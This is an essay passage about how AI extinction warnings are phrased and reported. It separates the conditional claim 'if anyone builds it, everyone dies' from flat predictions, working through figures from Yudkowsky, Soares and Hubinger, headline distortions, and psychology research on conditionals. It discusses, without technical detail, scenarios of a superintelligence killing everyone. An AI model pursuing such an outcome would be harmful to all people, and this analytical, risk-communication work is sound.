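An AI equivalent would be the probability of extinction by a stated year if companies and governments keep the policies they had on a stated date. Van Vuuren and colleagues count only policies that governments are officially carrying out, and leave out promises that no policy supports yet. By that rule, an estimate based on December 2026 policies would include American export controls on chips, and perhaps the outside audits under the White House accord once companies had arranged them, but not Amodei's proposed law or the Sanders and Casar bill.

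Forecasters could then repeat the calculation for other policies. One researcher's answers for 2050 might look like this, using invented figures and ignoring every danger except superintelligence built with current methods:

| What governments and companies do | Chance that somebody builds it | Chance that everyone dies if somebody does | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken existing rules | 60% | 70% | 42% |
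| Keep current policies | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Adopt a law like Amodei's | 45% | 45% | 20% |
| Agree on a worldwide ban | 5% | 60% | 3% |

The table shows how much the researcher thinks each policy would achieve, and she can fill it in without predicting what Congress will do. A law like Amodei's lowers her figure mostly by making the machine safer, while a ban lowers it by making the machine unlikely to be built. If she also gives the four rows probabilities of 20%, 50%, 25% and 5%, her overall estimate is about 29%. That is close to her current-policies figure only because she thinks the effects of stricter and weaker rules would roughly balance out.

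Parts of such a table already exist. The study of 272 experts compared business as usual with cost-effective precautions, and MIRI's figure of more than 90% is conditional on governments not responding aggressively. But the phrase "business as usual" caused trouble with RCP8.5, and it is no clearer for AI. It could mean that today's rules stay in force, that companies go on weakening their own rules as Anthropic did in February, or that AI keeps improving at its recent rate. If a panel's experts were all given the same dated list of policies, they would at least be answering the same question.

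The list would go out of date quickly, because an AI company can rewrite its safety rules within a day. Energy policies, by contrast, have effects that modellers can follow for years, since a coal power station may run for decades. Forecasters would probably have to update an AI figure several times a year, and readers would have to check its date.

### Where the comparison fails

Climate scientists agree on most of the physics and argue mostly about details, but they are still uncertain how much warming a given emissions path would cause. Hausfather's 90% range for the Medium scenario is 1.7°C wide, as large as the difference between his medians for the lowest and highest of the new scenarios. But even the bottom of that range is well above today's warming, and the models have to match more than a century of measurements.

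No comparable model exists for superintelligence. Averaging Carlsmith's estimate with MIRI's would be a poor substitute for a climate ensemble, because the two come from different arguments about somewhat different outcomes, and nobody has tested either against a real superintelligence. Soares's warning resembles a climate projection in that both are conditional, but it would be misleading to suggest that scientists agree as much about the consequences of superintelligence as they do about those of greenhouse gas emissions.

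Climate harm also increases with every fraction of a degree, whereas people usually treat extinction from AI as all or nothing. A country that aims for 2°C of warming and ends up at 2.3°C has still avoided the harm of 2.8°C, so a climate projection can be a temperature with no probability attached. An AI projection has to be a probability, and a policy that halves the risk still leaves either everyone dead or everyone alive. This difference depends partly on which outcomes forecasters choose to ask about. They could also ask about a million deaths, a permanent loss of human control or the death of a tenth of humanity, as some surveys have done, and these lesser disasters would be easier to learn from.

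Scientists could settle much of the argument over RCP8.5 by comparing it with measured emissions. The Mail & Guardian reports that greenhouse gas emissions were about 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, roughly 0.1 billion less than in 2024, and that this estimate is too uncertain to show whether emissions are falling. Over ten years, though, even imprecise measurements can show that emissions no longer follow a scenario. The closest equivalent for AI is probably computing power, because people can count chips and data centres. But the same number of chips could produce a harmless system or a dangerous one, depending on the method used to build it, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it.

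Emissions come from billions of people, whose separate decisions partly cancel out, so the total usually changes slowly. The decision to build superintelligence may lie with a few company executives and two or three governments, so one election, accident or change of mind could change the outcome. This makes Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection to probabilities even more relevant to AI. A single holdout also matters more. If one country refuses to cut its emissions, other countries' cuts still reduce warming, but if Soares is right, one company that goes ahead could kill everyone, however many others have stopped.

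A conditional warning is easier to act on, though, when only a few people make the decision. A driver who learns that the world is heading for 2.8°C of warming can do almost nothing about it alone, but Amodei and Altman can each decide whether their company builds advanced AI.

### What AI forecasters can borrow

Stating assumptions doesn't require agreed physics. It may be more useful where experts disagree, because it would distinguish people like Marta and Tom, whose totals matched. If someone says that extinction is 30% likely under the policies of December 2026, others can examine that claim even if they think the answer is 1%.

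"The default outcome" and "if we don't change course" could easily cause the same confusion about AI that "business as usual" caused about RCP8.5. A researcher may use these phrases to describe a world without regulation, while her readers think she means the future she expects. She can avoid this by stating which policies she assumes and whether she thinks they will last, and by labeling any worst case as a worst case.

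Schneider's argument applies to AI too, since people who hear only a conditional warning will make their own guess about whether anyone will build the machine. But the engineer who gives the warning doesn't have to supply that probability. Climate modellers leave the policy assumptions to people who study energy and economics, and AI researchers could leave P(B) to people who study companies and governments. Readers would then have both numbers, and could replace either one and keep the other.

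## Where speakers and reporters switch between the forms

People who warn about AI often use both forms, sometimes within one article. Some keep them separate: "If anyone builds this, everyone will die, and I think somebody probably will." That speaker has made two claims, and a listener can accept either without the other. Others state the conditional but then treat the condition as settled: "If anyone builds this, everyone will die, so my daughter will never grow up." The conclusion about the daughter also requires that somebody will build it, which the speaker hasn't argued. A reporter can make the same switch by quoting "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as a prediction that the world will end.

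One way to test a statement is to imagine that every country agreed tomorrow to ban superintelligence, and that the ban worked. A speaker who had kept the forms apart could feel relieved and still believe the conditional, while one who had treated the condition as settled would have to take back what she said about her daughter. A reporter who had written that the world was going to end would owe readers a correction, even though nothing the authors wrote would have turned out false. Someone who uses only one form isn't switching, however alarming that form is.

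### Yudkowsky from 2022 to 2025

In 2022 Yudkowsky announced that he and MIRI were adopting a strategy of "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and that survival "is unattainable" (quoted in Lawfare). Some readers took the announcement for an April Fools' joke, according to *DoomsdAI*, the Indian newspaper DT Next's reprint of a New York Times profile. A MIRI colleague later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that Yudkowsky had meant nearly all of it.

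That is an unconditional prediction, and Yudkowsky didn't confuse it with the conditional claim. He expected alignment research to fail and restraint by individual companies to make no difference. If DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, he thought, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later. So he put both P(B) and P(D|B) close to 100%.

He also gave people a reason to keep working. He proposed valuing safety work by how much it multiplied the odds of survival, so that going from 1 chance in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 would count about as much as going from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. A flat prediction doesn't have to imply despair, though most readers probably took "unattainable" that way.

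Yudkowsky's TIME article of 29 March 2023 is mostly conditional. He wrote that if people build a superhumanly smart AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances", everyone on Earth will most likely die. He allowed that people could in principle survive building one, given precision, preparation and new scientific insights. Friends had told him that people outside the industry often react to the danger by saying "maybe we should not build AGI, then". He said this gave him a tiny flash of hope, which suggests he thought people could still choose not to build it.

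Elsewhere in the same article he wrote as if the condition would be met. He described parents' grief at a daughter's first lost tooth, "thinking she's not going to get a chance to grow up". He also wrote that if governments adopted his policy, he and his partner would tell each other that a miracle had happened and that the girl now had a chance to live. Both passages assume that somebody will build the machine. Yudkowsky came closest to arguing for this assumption when he wrote that many researchers carry on because they think others would continue without them, but he didn't state it as a separate claim.

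He did so two days later, in a note on Twitter. He first restated the article's warning with its condition. Then he wrote that he didn't expect governments to adopt his proposal, and added, "I expect that we all die." He also wrote that this expectation would be proved wrong if a coalition of nuclear powers decided to enforce a halt. He kept the two forms clearly apart, but people who had read only the magazine wouldn't have seen the note.

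The note also made the conditional stronger. The article opened by arguing that everyone's death was the most likely result, but the note restated this as everyone "will die". The article itself ended with the stronger version, "If we go ahead on this everyone will die", so a reader with room for only one line could quote it as calling the outcome either most likely or certain.

### How readers took the TIME article

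In the discussion under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that no existing argument was rigorous enough to support that last sentence without uncertainty. Another commenter asked whether the same standard applied when companies talk as though people will still be alive after AGI. This commenter later agreed that Yudkowsky should have expressed some uncertainty, but pointed out that denying his sentence means only denying that everyone will die if people build AGI soon, not claiming that there is nothing to worry about.

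The commenter was right about the logic. People who put the risk at 30% and people who put it at zero both reject Yudkowsky's sentence. Someone can also reject it without taking a view on whether companies will go ahead. People arguing publicly about AI tend to overlook the positions in between, because the denial that gets attention is the equally absolute claim that AI won't kill anyone.

Readers of another copy, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum, disagreed about which form Yudkowsky had used. One attached a condition, writing that his plan made sense if, as he believed, "p(doom | business as usual)>99%", and was insane if the true figure was below 20%. Another described him as 99% sure of doom, with no condition. The article contains no such percentage.

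The conditional estimate is the useful one for debating a ban, because an overall estimate may already account for the chance of one. Suppose officials believe that the risk is 90% without a ban and nearly zero with one, and that a ban is 80% likely. Their overall estimate would be about 18%. They would be wrong to conclude that 18% is too low to justify a ban, because the estimate is that low mainly because they expect one.

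People also dropped a condition from Yudkowsky's proposed policy. He wrote that if a country outside an international agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, governments should be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike, even at some risk of a nuclear exchange. If the threat deterred the country from building it, no strike would be needed. Several LessWrong readers nevertheless described this as a call for violence, and one suggested that it was, strictly speaking, a "(conditional)" one. Yudkowsky complained in his note that people were accusing him of proposing nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign, which he hadn't done.

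The New York Times profile kept Yudkowsky's position conditional but changed the condition. The reporter described him as willing to bomb data centres if rogue nations developed superhuman AI "in violation of international agreements". Yudkowsky had been writing about countries that never signed such agreements. Striking those countries is much harder to defend, because they would not be breaking a treaty they hadn't joined. He conceded that such a strike would be extraordinary.

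Columnists varied in how carefully they described the warning. BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023) introduced it as a "prediction of doom" but then quoted two of the conditional sentences with their conditions, so readers could see that the warning was conditional.

*Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (Pessimists Archive, 2023) quotes Yudkowsky's sentence from TIME but replaces "under anything remotely like the current circumstances" with an ellipsis. The shortened sentence is still conditional on building a superhumanly smart AI, but Yudkowsky now appears to condemn every way of building one, including methods nobody has invented yet.

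The newsletter also compares him with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist known for his warnings about overpopulation, and quotes Ehrlich's prophecy that the end would come "Sometime in the next 15 years". That prediction was unconditional and had a deadline, so anyone could check it after fifteen years. Because the TIME sentence has no deadline, the passing of time alone can't refute it. This difference makes Ehrlich a poor comparison, though a sceptic could reasonably consider the lack of a deadline a weakness.

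### The 99.5% figure

The New York Times originally published the profile under the headline *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025). The headline contains a little of both forms, because a prophet foretells what will happen, but someone who wants to shut AI down presumably thinks people still can. In the profile's first sentence, the reporter recalls Yudkowsky telling him when they first met that there was a 99.5% chance that AI was going to kill him.

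The reporter gives neither the date of that meeting nor Yudkowsky's exact words, so readers can't tell from the profile whether he said "if". Without an "if", the claim is extremely strong. Even if the machine were certain to kill everyone, the chance of somebody building it would have to be at least 99.5%, assuming no other AI killed the reporter first. That would leave at most a 0.5% chance that a treaty, a technical plateau, a safer method or anything else would keep it from being built.

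The figure is stranger still because the reporter might die of something else. If his chance of dying from ordinary causes is 0.2% a year, it would reach the remaining half a percentage point in two and a half years. Taken literally, Yudkowsky was predicting that AI would kill the man almost at once. He more likely meant that he was nearly certain, and didn't mean the decimal place to be taken seriously. He has since stopped giving such numbers and told the reporter that other people should stop too.

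The reporter put his own p(doom) between 5 and 10%. He also saw "essentially no chance" of stopping AI development through treaties and controls on chips, so he and Yudkowsky hardly disagree about governments. He is rather like Tom, who thought that somebody would almost certainly build the machine and that it would probably be safe. If the reporter expects development to continue but his p(doom) is still that low, he must either doubt that development will lead to superintelligence or think that superintelligence would probably not kill everyone.

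Yudkowsky's work between these statements suggests that he didn't consider governments hopeless. Harlan (2024), in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, reported that the institute had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and had made public communication and policy change its top priority. Both are ways of lowering P(B). By 2025 Yudkowsky was saying that he would call his book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty, and that any other result would be a "consolation prize on the way to death". He first leaves open whether the condition will be met, then talks as if it will be.

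### The book's "would"

Steven Levy of WIRED remarked that the "would" in the book's subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, should read "will". The correction fits what Yudkowsky expects, since he had written in 2023 that he expected everyone to die, but it doesn't fit what the book sets out to show. An argument about how neural networks acquire aims can support "would", but to justify "will" the authors would also have to show that no government or company will stop in time. They wrote the book partly to make one stop.

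Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes a similar change without noting it. It attributes to Yudkowsky and Soares the belief that AI research will "inevitably produce superintelligent machines" and that these will inevitably kill everyone. The book provides some basis for this. *Book Review*, a long discussion on GreaterWrong, quotes a passage in which they recall MIRI's early message that superintelligent AI "will predictably be developed at some point".

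But "at some point" allows for any method and any century. Somebody could be sure that people will eventually build superintelligence and still hope that they wait until they know how to do it safely. The book's warning is about a machine built with something like current techniques and understanding. Reason's reviewer also describes the book's proposals, which include limits on owning advanced chips, criminal penalties for AI research and a coalition to destroy rogue data centres. The authors would not propose these measures if they thought the outcome was inevitable.

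The misreading barely affects the reviewer's main argument, which is about the conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. The reviewer objects that this makes every intelligent system an agent by definition, even though a system can do one without the other. Google Maps, for example, predicts how long a commute will take but can't drive the car. The reviewer argues that language models only predict, and that the parts of an AI agent that set goals and make plans rely on traditional software that engineers can read. If that were right, P(D|B) could be low even if someone was very likely to build the machine.

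The point about definitions is good, but the point about agents is outdated. Companies now use reinforcement learning to train models to complete long tasks, so much of an agent's planning comes from training rather than hand-written code.

The reviewer also charges that talk of "inevitable omnicide" makes people more willing to concentrate power in governments and established firms, and risks inviting terrorism. The word "inevitable" matters more to this charge. Desperation seems a more natural response to hearing that everyone is going to die than to hearing that everyone will die unless people stop a particular project. If so, a reviewer who worries about desperate readers has a reason to keep the condition when reporting the claim.

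Other people who introduced the book kept a condition, but not quite the same one. Jon Bateman opened his interview with Soares for the Carnegie Endowment by saying that AI has put humanity on a path to extinction "unless we can get together as an international community". The podcast notes in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* present the claim that extinction is almost certain if "we keep going down the path we're on".

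Both conditions are about what societies do, whereas the book's condition is about what somebody builds. The difference affects how likely extinction is. Suppose the present path has a 60% chance of leading to superintelligence, because the technology might stall, and a superintelligence would be 95% likely to kill everyone. The risk of extinction on the present path is then 57%. Somebody with those estimates could agree almost entirely with the book but would have to reject the Centre's "almost certainly".

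One question accompanying Soares's interview on Clearer Thinking is whether the "death sentence" scenario is a realistic prediction or a worst-case thought experiment. Soares thinks death is the ordinary result of building superintelligence, so he doesn't regard the scenario as a worst case. But he isn't predicting that it will happen, because people might not build superintelligence. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, is closer to the book when it discusses delaying superintelligence everywhere until somebody has guaranteed alignment.

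### What Soares's figures imply

In the autumn of 2026, Soares gave an overall probability. Business Today quotes him as answering "More than 50% that we don't have a decade" when asked whether humans might not be around in ten years. MIRI's research leadership had already put the chance of extinction at more than 90% without an aggressive policy response. If Soares, the institute's president, shares that view, readers can roughly infer from the two figures what he expects governments and companies to do.

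Let q be the chance that the world stays on its present course and that superintelligence arrives within ten years. If the risk is 90% in that case and negligible otherwise, an overall risk of 50% requires

0.90 × q = 0.50,

so q is about 56%. Soares said more than 50%, so at a conditional risk of 90% he must put q at 56% or higher.

The minimum value of q depends slightly on the assumptions. MIRI's figure is "upward of" 90%, and if the conditional risk is 99%, q need only be about 51%. If the conditional risk is 90% but there is also a 10% risk of extinction when governments do act or the machine comes late, q can be as low as 50%, since 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.50. On any of these assumptions, Soares thinks it at least as likely as not that nobody will change course in time.

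Because q covers two things, it says less about governments than it seems to. The machine has to arrive within ten years, and the course has to hold until then. The less likely Soares considers an early arrival, the more certain he must be that governments will do nothing:

| Chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years if the course holds | Chance that the course holds, for q to reach 56% |
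|---|---|
| 100% | 56% |
| 80% | 69% |
| 70% | 79% |
| 60% | 93% |

If he thought an early arrival was less than 56% likely, the 90% and 50% figures would contradict each other even if he were certain about governments.

But the time frames don't match exactly. MIRI's 90% has no deadline, so some of it may cover machines that arrive after 2036. A machine built in 2035 might also take more than a year to kill everyone. Both would push q above 56%. The figures were also given about a year apart, one by a group and the other by Soares for himself. He may have become more worried about the technology between the two, or less hopeful about politics. The 56% is inferred from his figures, and he has not forecast it himself.

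Even so, a q of 56% helps explain how Soares could also say in the same interview that extinction was not inevitable. It leaves a 44% chance that governments act or that the machine takes longer, which is far more than Yudkowsky left in 2022. Soares does well on the test of the imaginary ban, because he could drop the 50% the day after the ban and still stand by everything in the book.

His decision to stop saving for retirement is harder to interpret. Business Today treats it as a sign of how seriously he takes his own estimate. It is evidence that he expects somebody to build the machine, because a person who believed only the conditional claim would go on saving. But he stopped around 2016, so he can't have based the decision on what he thinks about the ten years after 2026.

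A 50% chance of extinction also wouldn't make saving pointless. It would halve the expected benefit, but someone who didn't save would still have an even chance of being old without a pension. Soares may put the risk over his whole working life well above 50%, or he may think that if people do survive superintelligence, money saved in the 2010s won't matter much. Either would explain his choice better than the figure newspapers printed next to it.

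Soares sometimes uses the unconditional form himself. According to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, he told the interviewer that he isn't one of the people who say AI will cause mass unemployment, but one of those who say AI will kill all humans. He joked that everyone would have a job until just before the end. The phrase is harmless as a label for a school of thought. But he had just put the chance at a little over half and called the outcome avoidable, so quoting the phrase on its own would misrepresent him, though he would be largely to blame for wording it that way.

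He has also used other people's overall estimates as though they were conditional. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), he imagines a plane with no landing gear, whose crew plan to build some during the flight and give themselves an 80% chance of success. Nobody would board it, and the 20% risk of a crash applies only to people who do. He then adds that even the optimists among AI's builders see "like a 10% chance this kills us all".

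If those optimists are giving overall estimates, their 10% already accounts for the chance that the plane never takes off. If there is an even chance that the airline cancels the flight, a 10% overall chance of a crash means a 20% chance if the plane takes off. So when Soares uses an overall figure in place of a conditional one, he makes the optimists sound more optimistic than they are. The same goes for his September 2026 essay, where he reported a mainstream view that the risk is at least 10% "if we rush". An overall estimate of 10% does support that "at least", as long as rushing adds to the danger.

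### Coxon and Hubinger

The best-known statements of 2026 were unconditional. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years working on pretraining there and at OpenAI, he wrote that AI's builders sincerely think "it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios.

"Could" commits a speaker to very little, since a researcher can say that AI could kill everyone whether they put the risk at 2% or 90%. Coxon was also reporting what other people believed, including executives who, he wrote, sound calmer in the press than in private. He plainly expected the companies to continue, since he accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". But he gave neither a conditional probability nor an overall one.

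Evan Hubinger supplied one of them the same day, writing that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". This turned a possibility into an unconditional prediction with a time frame. It may also have started the confusion between "this decade" and "the next decade", since Coxon had written about the first and Hubinger about the second.

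Hubinger mentioned in the same post that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, which is a reason for a high P(D|B). But his figure also depends on whether Anthropic or anyone else builds it without such a plan, and he didn't estimate how likely that is. He could reach 10% overall by agreeing with MIRI that the risk is 90% once somebody builds the machine and putting the chance of that at 11%, or by being sure that somebody will build it and putting the conditional risk at about 10%. People on both sides quoted his number without knowing whether he was nearly as worried about the machine as Soares was or many times less worried.

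He also considers the risk from existing models low, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* for the San Francisco news site SFist. He worries that more capable systems could eventually improve themselves until they threaten everyone. This is consistent with his 10% estimate, which covers whatever companies build between now and 2036. Distinguishing existing models from future ones doesn't make the estimate conditional, but it would have helped readers who heard "AI could kill all humans" and thought of the chatbot on their phones.

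Axios accurately reported Hubinger's figure as the odds of human extinction within ten years. It also described how people inside and outside AI labs heard the figure differently. A p(doom) of 10% can be lab shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, but to outsiders it sounds like Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Many people concluded that Hubinger either had blundered or was advertising his employer's product. The same article also reported a conditional claim accurately, quoting Christiano's warning with its condition about alignment.

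### Changes in the headlines

Maxwell's article makes a flat prediction conditional. It opens by reporting that Hubinger sees a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans in the future "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger had not attached. Maxwell may have meant only to explain why Hubinger was worried, but the phrase changes which risk the 10% describes. If there is an even chance of proper safeguards, and they would remove the danger completely, a 10% risk without them is a 5% risk overall. On the same assumptions, Hubinger's overall risk of more than 10% would mean a risk of more than 20% without safeguards.

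Her headline gives the figure as 10%, but Hubinger had written more than 10%. Somebody who thinks the risk is 40% could truthfully have posted the same thing. The article prints his post in full further down, where a careful reader could find both the "more than" and the missing condition, but people who saw only the headline or the first sentence would miss them.

Sözcü's editors made Soares's claim stronger by running his interview under a headline announcing that everyone will die within ten years. The article gives his estimate as over 50% and, under its own subheading, reports that he doesn't consider the end inevitable. The headline therefore omits a chance of survival that might be as high as 49%. The article also describes the September posts from Anthropic as a similar warning of extinction within ten years. The two warnings are similar only if the probabilities are ignored, because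 Hubinger puts the risk at 11% and so expects humanity to survive.

These examples don't show how often reporters add or drop a condition, or whether they exaggerate warnings more often than they soften them. To find out, somebody would have to compare a large sample of articles with what the speakers originally said. It would help to separate headlines from the text below them, because both of these articles give the correct figure in the text.

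Lack of space doesn't explain the errors very well. Adding the word "over" before the 10% would have made Maxwell's headline accurate. Sözcü could have printed "over 50%" without a second line. Conditions take up more room than percentages, but Yudkowsky and Soares fitted theirs into a six-word title.

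## How audiences understand a conditional warning

People can read every word of a warning and still miss its condition. Psychologists and linguists have studied how people understand "if" using coloured chips, weather forecasts and offers to pay for mowing the lawn. Most of this research is not about AI, so applying it to Soares's warning takes some guesswork.

### Supposing that somebody builds it

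The main account of how people judge "if X, then Y" goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1929. A person supposes that X is true, changes her other beliefs only as much as she must, and judges how likely Y then seems. Psychologists call this the Ramsey test. Someone who applies it to "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" imagines that a company has built the machine and estimates P(D|B), the probability that everyone dies given that it is built.

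Evans, Handley and Over (2003), in *Conditionals and conditional probability*, ran three experiments to test whether people judge conditionals this way. They told participants how many cases there were of each kind (A with B, A without B, B without A, and neither) and asked how likely a statement of the form "if A then B" was.

The seven chips in *Understanding Conditionals in the East*, a later study with Chinese and Japanese participants, show how an answer can reveal a person's reasoning. Three chips are square and black, one is square and white, two are round and black, and one is round and white. Somebody picks a chip at random. There are three plausible answers to how likely it is that "if the chip is square, then it is black":

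- **3/4**, the conditional probability, because three of the four square chips are black.
- **3/7**, the conjunction, because three of the seven chips are both square and black.
- **6/7**, the material conditional, because only the square white chip makes the statement false on the logician's reading.

Evans and colleagues could reject the material conditional as an account of how people answer, because half of their participants used the conditional probability and most of the rest used the conjunction. Other researchers have found the same split many times. *The empirical study of norms is just what we are missing* reports that nearly half of adults read a conditional as a conjunction, as do most 12-year-olds. Many adults who start with the conjunction switch to the conditional probability during the experiment without anyone correcting them.

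López-Astorga, Ragni and Johnson-Laird (2021), in *The probability of conditionals*, attribute the conjunction answer to intuition. They say a person thinking quickly pictures only the case that would make the sentence true, a square black chip, and leaves out the square white one. Over and Evans (2003), in *The probability of conditionals*, think people carry out the Ramsey test in two stages, and say this can explain both answers.

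With an AI warning, the two answers can differ widely. Someone who uses the conjunction judges how likely it is that somebody will build the machine and everyone will die, which is almost the unconditional prediction. Marta, who put P(B) at 20% and P(D|B) at 90% in the earlier example, would call Soares's warning only 18% likely if she used the conjunction. If half of a group with Marta's beliefs answered each way, their average would be 54%, which none of them believes. Tom's answer would be about 20% on either reading, because he thinks somebody will almost certainly build the machine. The conjunction therefore distorts answers most among people who doubt that anyone will build it.

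Listeners may understand realistic warnings better than statements about chips. Over, Hadjichristidis and colleagues ran three experiments on conditionals about causes. They asked people how likely each combination of A and B was, then used the answers to calculate how likely each person thought A was, and how likely B was with and without A. They then checked which of these figures predicted the probability the person had given to "if A, then B". The results supported the conditional probability account, which holds that people judge such a sentence by how likely B is given A.

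### When "if" sounds like "only if"

In 1971 the linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky discussed sentences such as "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars". A listener will usually assume that she gets nothing if she doesn't mow it, although the speaker hasn't said so. Geis and Zwicky called this *conditional perfection*, the tendency to hear "if A then B" as also meaning "if not A then not B".

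A listener who hears "if" as "only if" in "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" concludes that everyone will be safe as long as nobody builds superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares don't promise that, since weaker AI might still kill everyone. If the chance of that is about 2%, as in the earlier example of 1,000 futures, the listener's mistake is small.

A more detailed condition can lead to worse mistakes. An executive who hears that superintelligence built "with current methods" would kill everyone may infer that other methods are safe. If her engineers have just changed how they train their models, she may feel reassured, though Yudkowsky thinks any black-box method would cause much the same problems. Someone who hears MIRI's warning about superintelligence "this decade" may assume that a machine built in 2031 would be harmless.

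Whether people take "if" to mean "only if" depends on the context. Evcen, Bale and Barner describe a household where mowing the lawn, doing the dishes and cleaning the pool all earn rewards. There, "If Mary mows the lawn, she will receive $5" suggests that she won't get $5 for the other jobs. Similarly, a reader who has just finished an article about bioterrorism and autonomous weapons might take the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to mean that only superintelligence could kill everyone. A reader who had asked what would happen if OpenAI succeeded in building superintelligence would have less reason to read it that way.

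People may also make this inference less regularly than Geis and Zwicky supposed. In some reasoning experiments, they seem to make it only after the experimenter adds a surprising fact, such as that Mary has received her $5, and asks whether she mowed the lawn. A speaker can also rule it out by adding one sentence, such as "Even if nobody builds superintelligence, weaker systems could kill a great many people."

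### Reading a possible future as the actual one

A listener might also drop the condition and hear a definite forecast. The closest research concerns uncertain weather forecasts, which people sometimes read as certain. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, call this the deterministic construal error. In one of their experiments, participants saw a forecast temperature with a bracket showing the range that had an 80% chance of containing the actual temperature. Although a prominent key explained the bracket, 36% of participants took the top of the range for the daytime high and the bottom for the nighttime low.

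Joslyn and Savelli tried broken lines, blurred ends and a key inside the picture, but people kept making the mistake at about the same rate. Some made it even when the forecast gave one temperature with a plus-or-minus figure, although this required arithmetic. When the same information was given only as text, 94% identified the right temperatures. The researchers suspect that people prefer a single outcome because it is easier to think about, especially when they expect to see one. Many weather sites show a daily high and low.

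The success of plain text is encouraging for AI warnings, which people usually give in words. But people misread verbal forecasts too. When German respondents saw a 30% chance of rain, most thought it would rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time. Someone could similarly take a 10% chance of extinction to mean that AI will kill a tenth of humanity, an outcome close to the one the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about in 2026.

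Vague words leave even more room for misunderstanding. Joslyn and Savelli cite studies in which people took "likely" to mean anything from 50% to 99%, while their answers for "possible" clustered around 5% and 55%. Two people reading Soares's "most likely outcome" or Coxon's "could kill us all" could therefore infer very different probabilities.

People don't necessarily take a definite forecast literally. Participants who saw only a single forecast temperature expected a wider range of possible temperatures than those who saw an 80% range, and they correctly expected forecasts further ahead to be less reliable. A reader who sees "AI will kill everyone" may likewise discount it by an amount the speaker can't control. In experiments by Joslyn and her colleagues, numerical probabilities led to more trust and better decisions than single-value forecasts, among people with and without a college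 education.

Warming by 2100, unlike tomorrow's temperature, depends on what the audience does. In *The unseen uncertainties in climate change*, McMahon, Stauffacher and Knutti (2015) tested whether readers notice this by interviewing 43 people, including members of parliament, officials, journalists and academics, about a well-known IPCC graph of twenty-first-century warming. The graph's main coloured lines show different emissions scenarios, and the shading around each line shows how much the climate models' projections differ.

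Only the three climate scientists in the sample could clearly separate uncertainty about future emissions from uncertainty in the climate models. Others took each coloured line for a different model, so they attributed the whole spread to the science and overlooked the choices people would make about emissions. One Swiss member of parliament concluded that it would be "impossible to model the climate with any level of accuracy". Most participants had understood the difference between a scenario and a model when the interviewers asked about it in general terms, but couldn't find it in the graph.

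McMahon and colleagues recruited a small group of interested people, so their results don't show how common the mistake is among policymakers. They also couldn't tell whether the idea was hard to understand or the graph was badly designed. But readers could easily make the same mistake about AI. If a newspaper prints estimates of 5%, 50% and 90% side by side, a reader will probably conclude that experts know almost nothing about AI, even if much of the spread comes from different expectations about laws and treaties.

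### Believing a warning and acting on it

People can believe a warning without expecting it to change anyone's behaviour. The psychologists Ohm and Thompson studied promises, threats, tips and warnings, which speakers use to influence a listener's behaviour. Participants' judgements of whether such a statement was true closely followed the probability of the consequence if the listener took the action it mentioned. Their judgements of how well it would change behaviour depended on how probable the consequence was if the listener didn't take that action.

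A doctor's warning to a smoker, "If you keep smoking, this will kill you," can be true and still give him little reason to quit if his lungs are so damaged that he will die soon anyway. His reason to quit depends on both his chance of dying if he keeps smoking and his chance of dying if he stops.

Suppose two people agree with Soares and put P(D|B), the chance of extinction if someone builds the machine, at 90%. The first thinks the chance of extinction if nobody builds it is 2%. The second puts it at 60% because she expects armies or terrorists to kill everyone with weaker AI. Preventing the machine would lower the risk by 88 percentage points on the first person's estimates and by 30 on the second's. Both accept the warning, but the second has less reason to campaign for a ban.

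Conditional perfection may therefore make a warning more persuasive. A listener who wrongly hears Soares promise safety if nobody builds superintelligence has more reason to want a ban. But Ohm and Thompson measured how effective people thought the statements would be, not whether anyone acted on them.

The smoker can also meet or avoid the condition himself, whereas most people who hear Soares's warning can't. If an action changes only the chance that somebody builds the machine, the law of total probability gives its effect on the risk of extinction:

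reduction in P(D) = reduction in P(B) × [P(D|B) − P(D|not B)].

If the risk is 90% with B and 2% without it, a chief executive who could lower P(B) by five percentage points by stopping work would lower the overall risk by 4.4 points. A nurse who writes to her member of parliament might lower the overall risk by less than a millionth of a point. She could agree with everything Soares says and still think the warning is meant for somebody else.

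The word "anyone" may make listeners more likely to turn a conditional warning into a flat prediction, even when headlines keep the condition. If ten companies each had an independent 10% chance of building the machine, the chance that at least one would build it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A listener who thinks about how many companies and governments would have to hold back may decide that somebody is bound to go ahead.

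### Fear and something to do about it

Health researchers have argued for decades about whether frightening people changes their behavior. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes three defensive reactions that Janis and Feshbach identified in 1953. People may avoid thinking about the subject, turn against the person giving the warning, or forget the message and play down the threat. Some people who accused Hubinger of advertising Anthropic's products may have been reacting defensively, although there can also be good reasons to distrust a company's employees.

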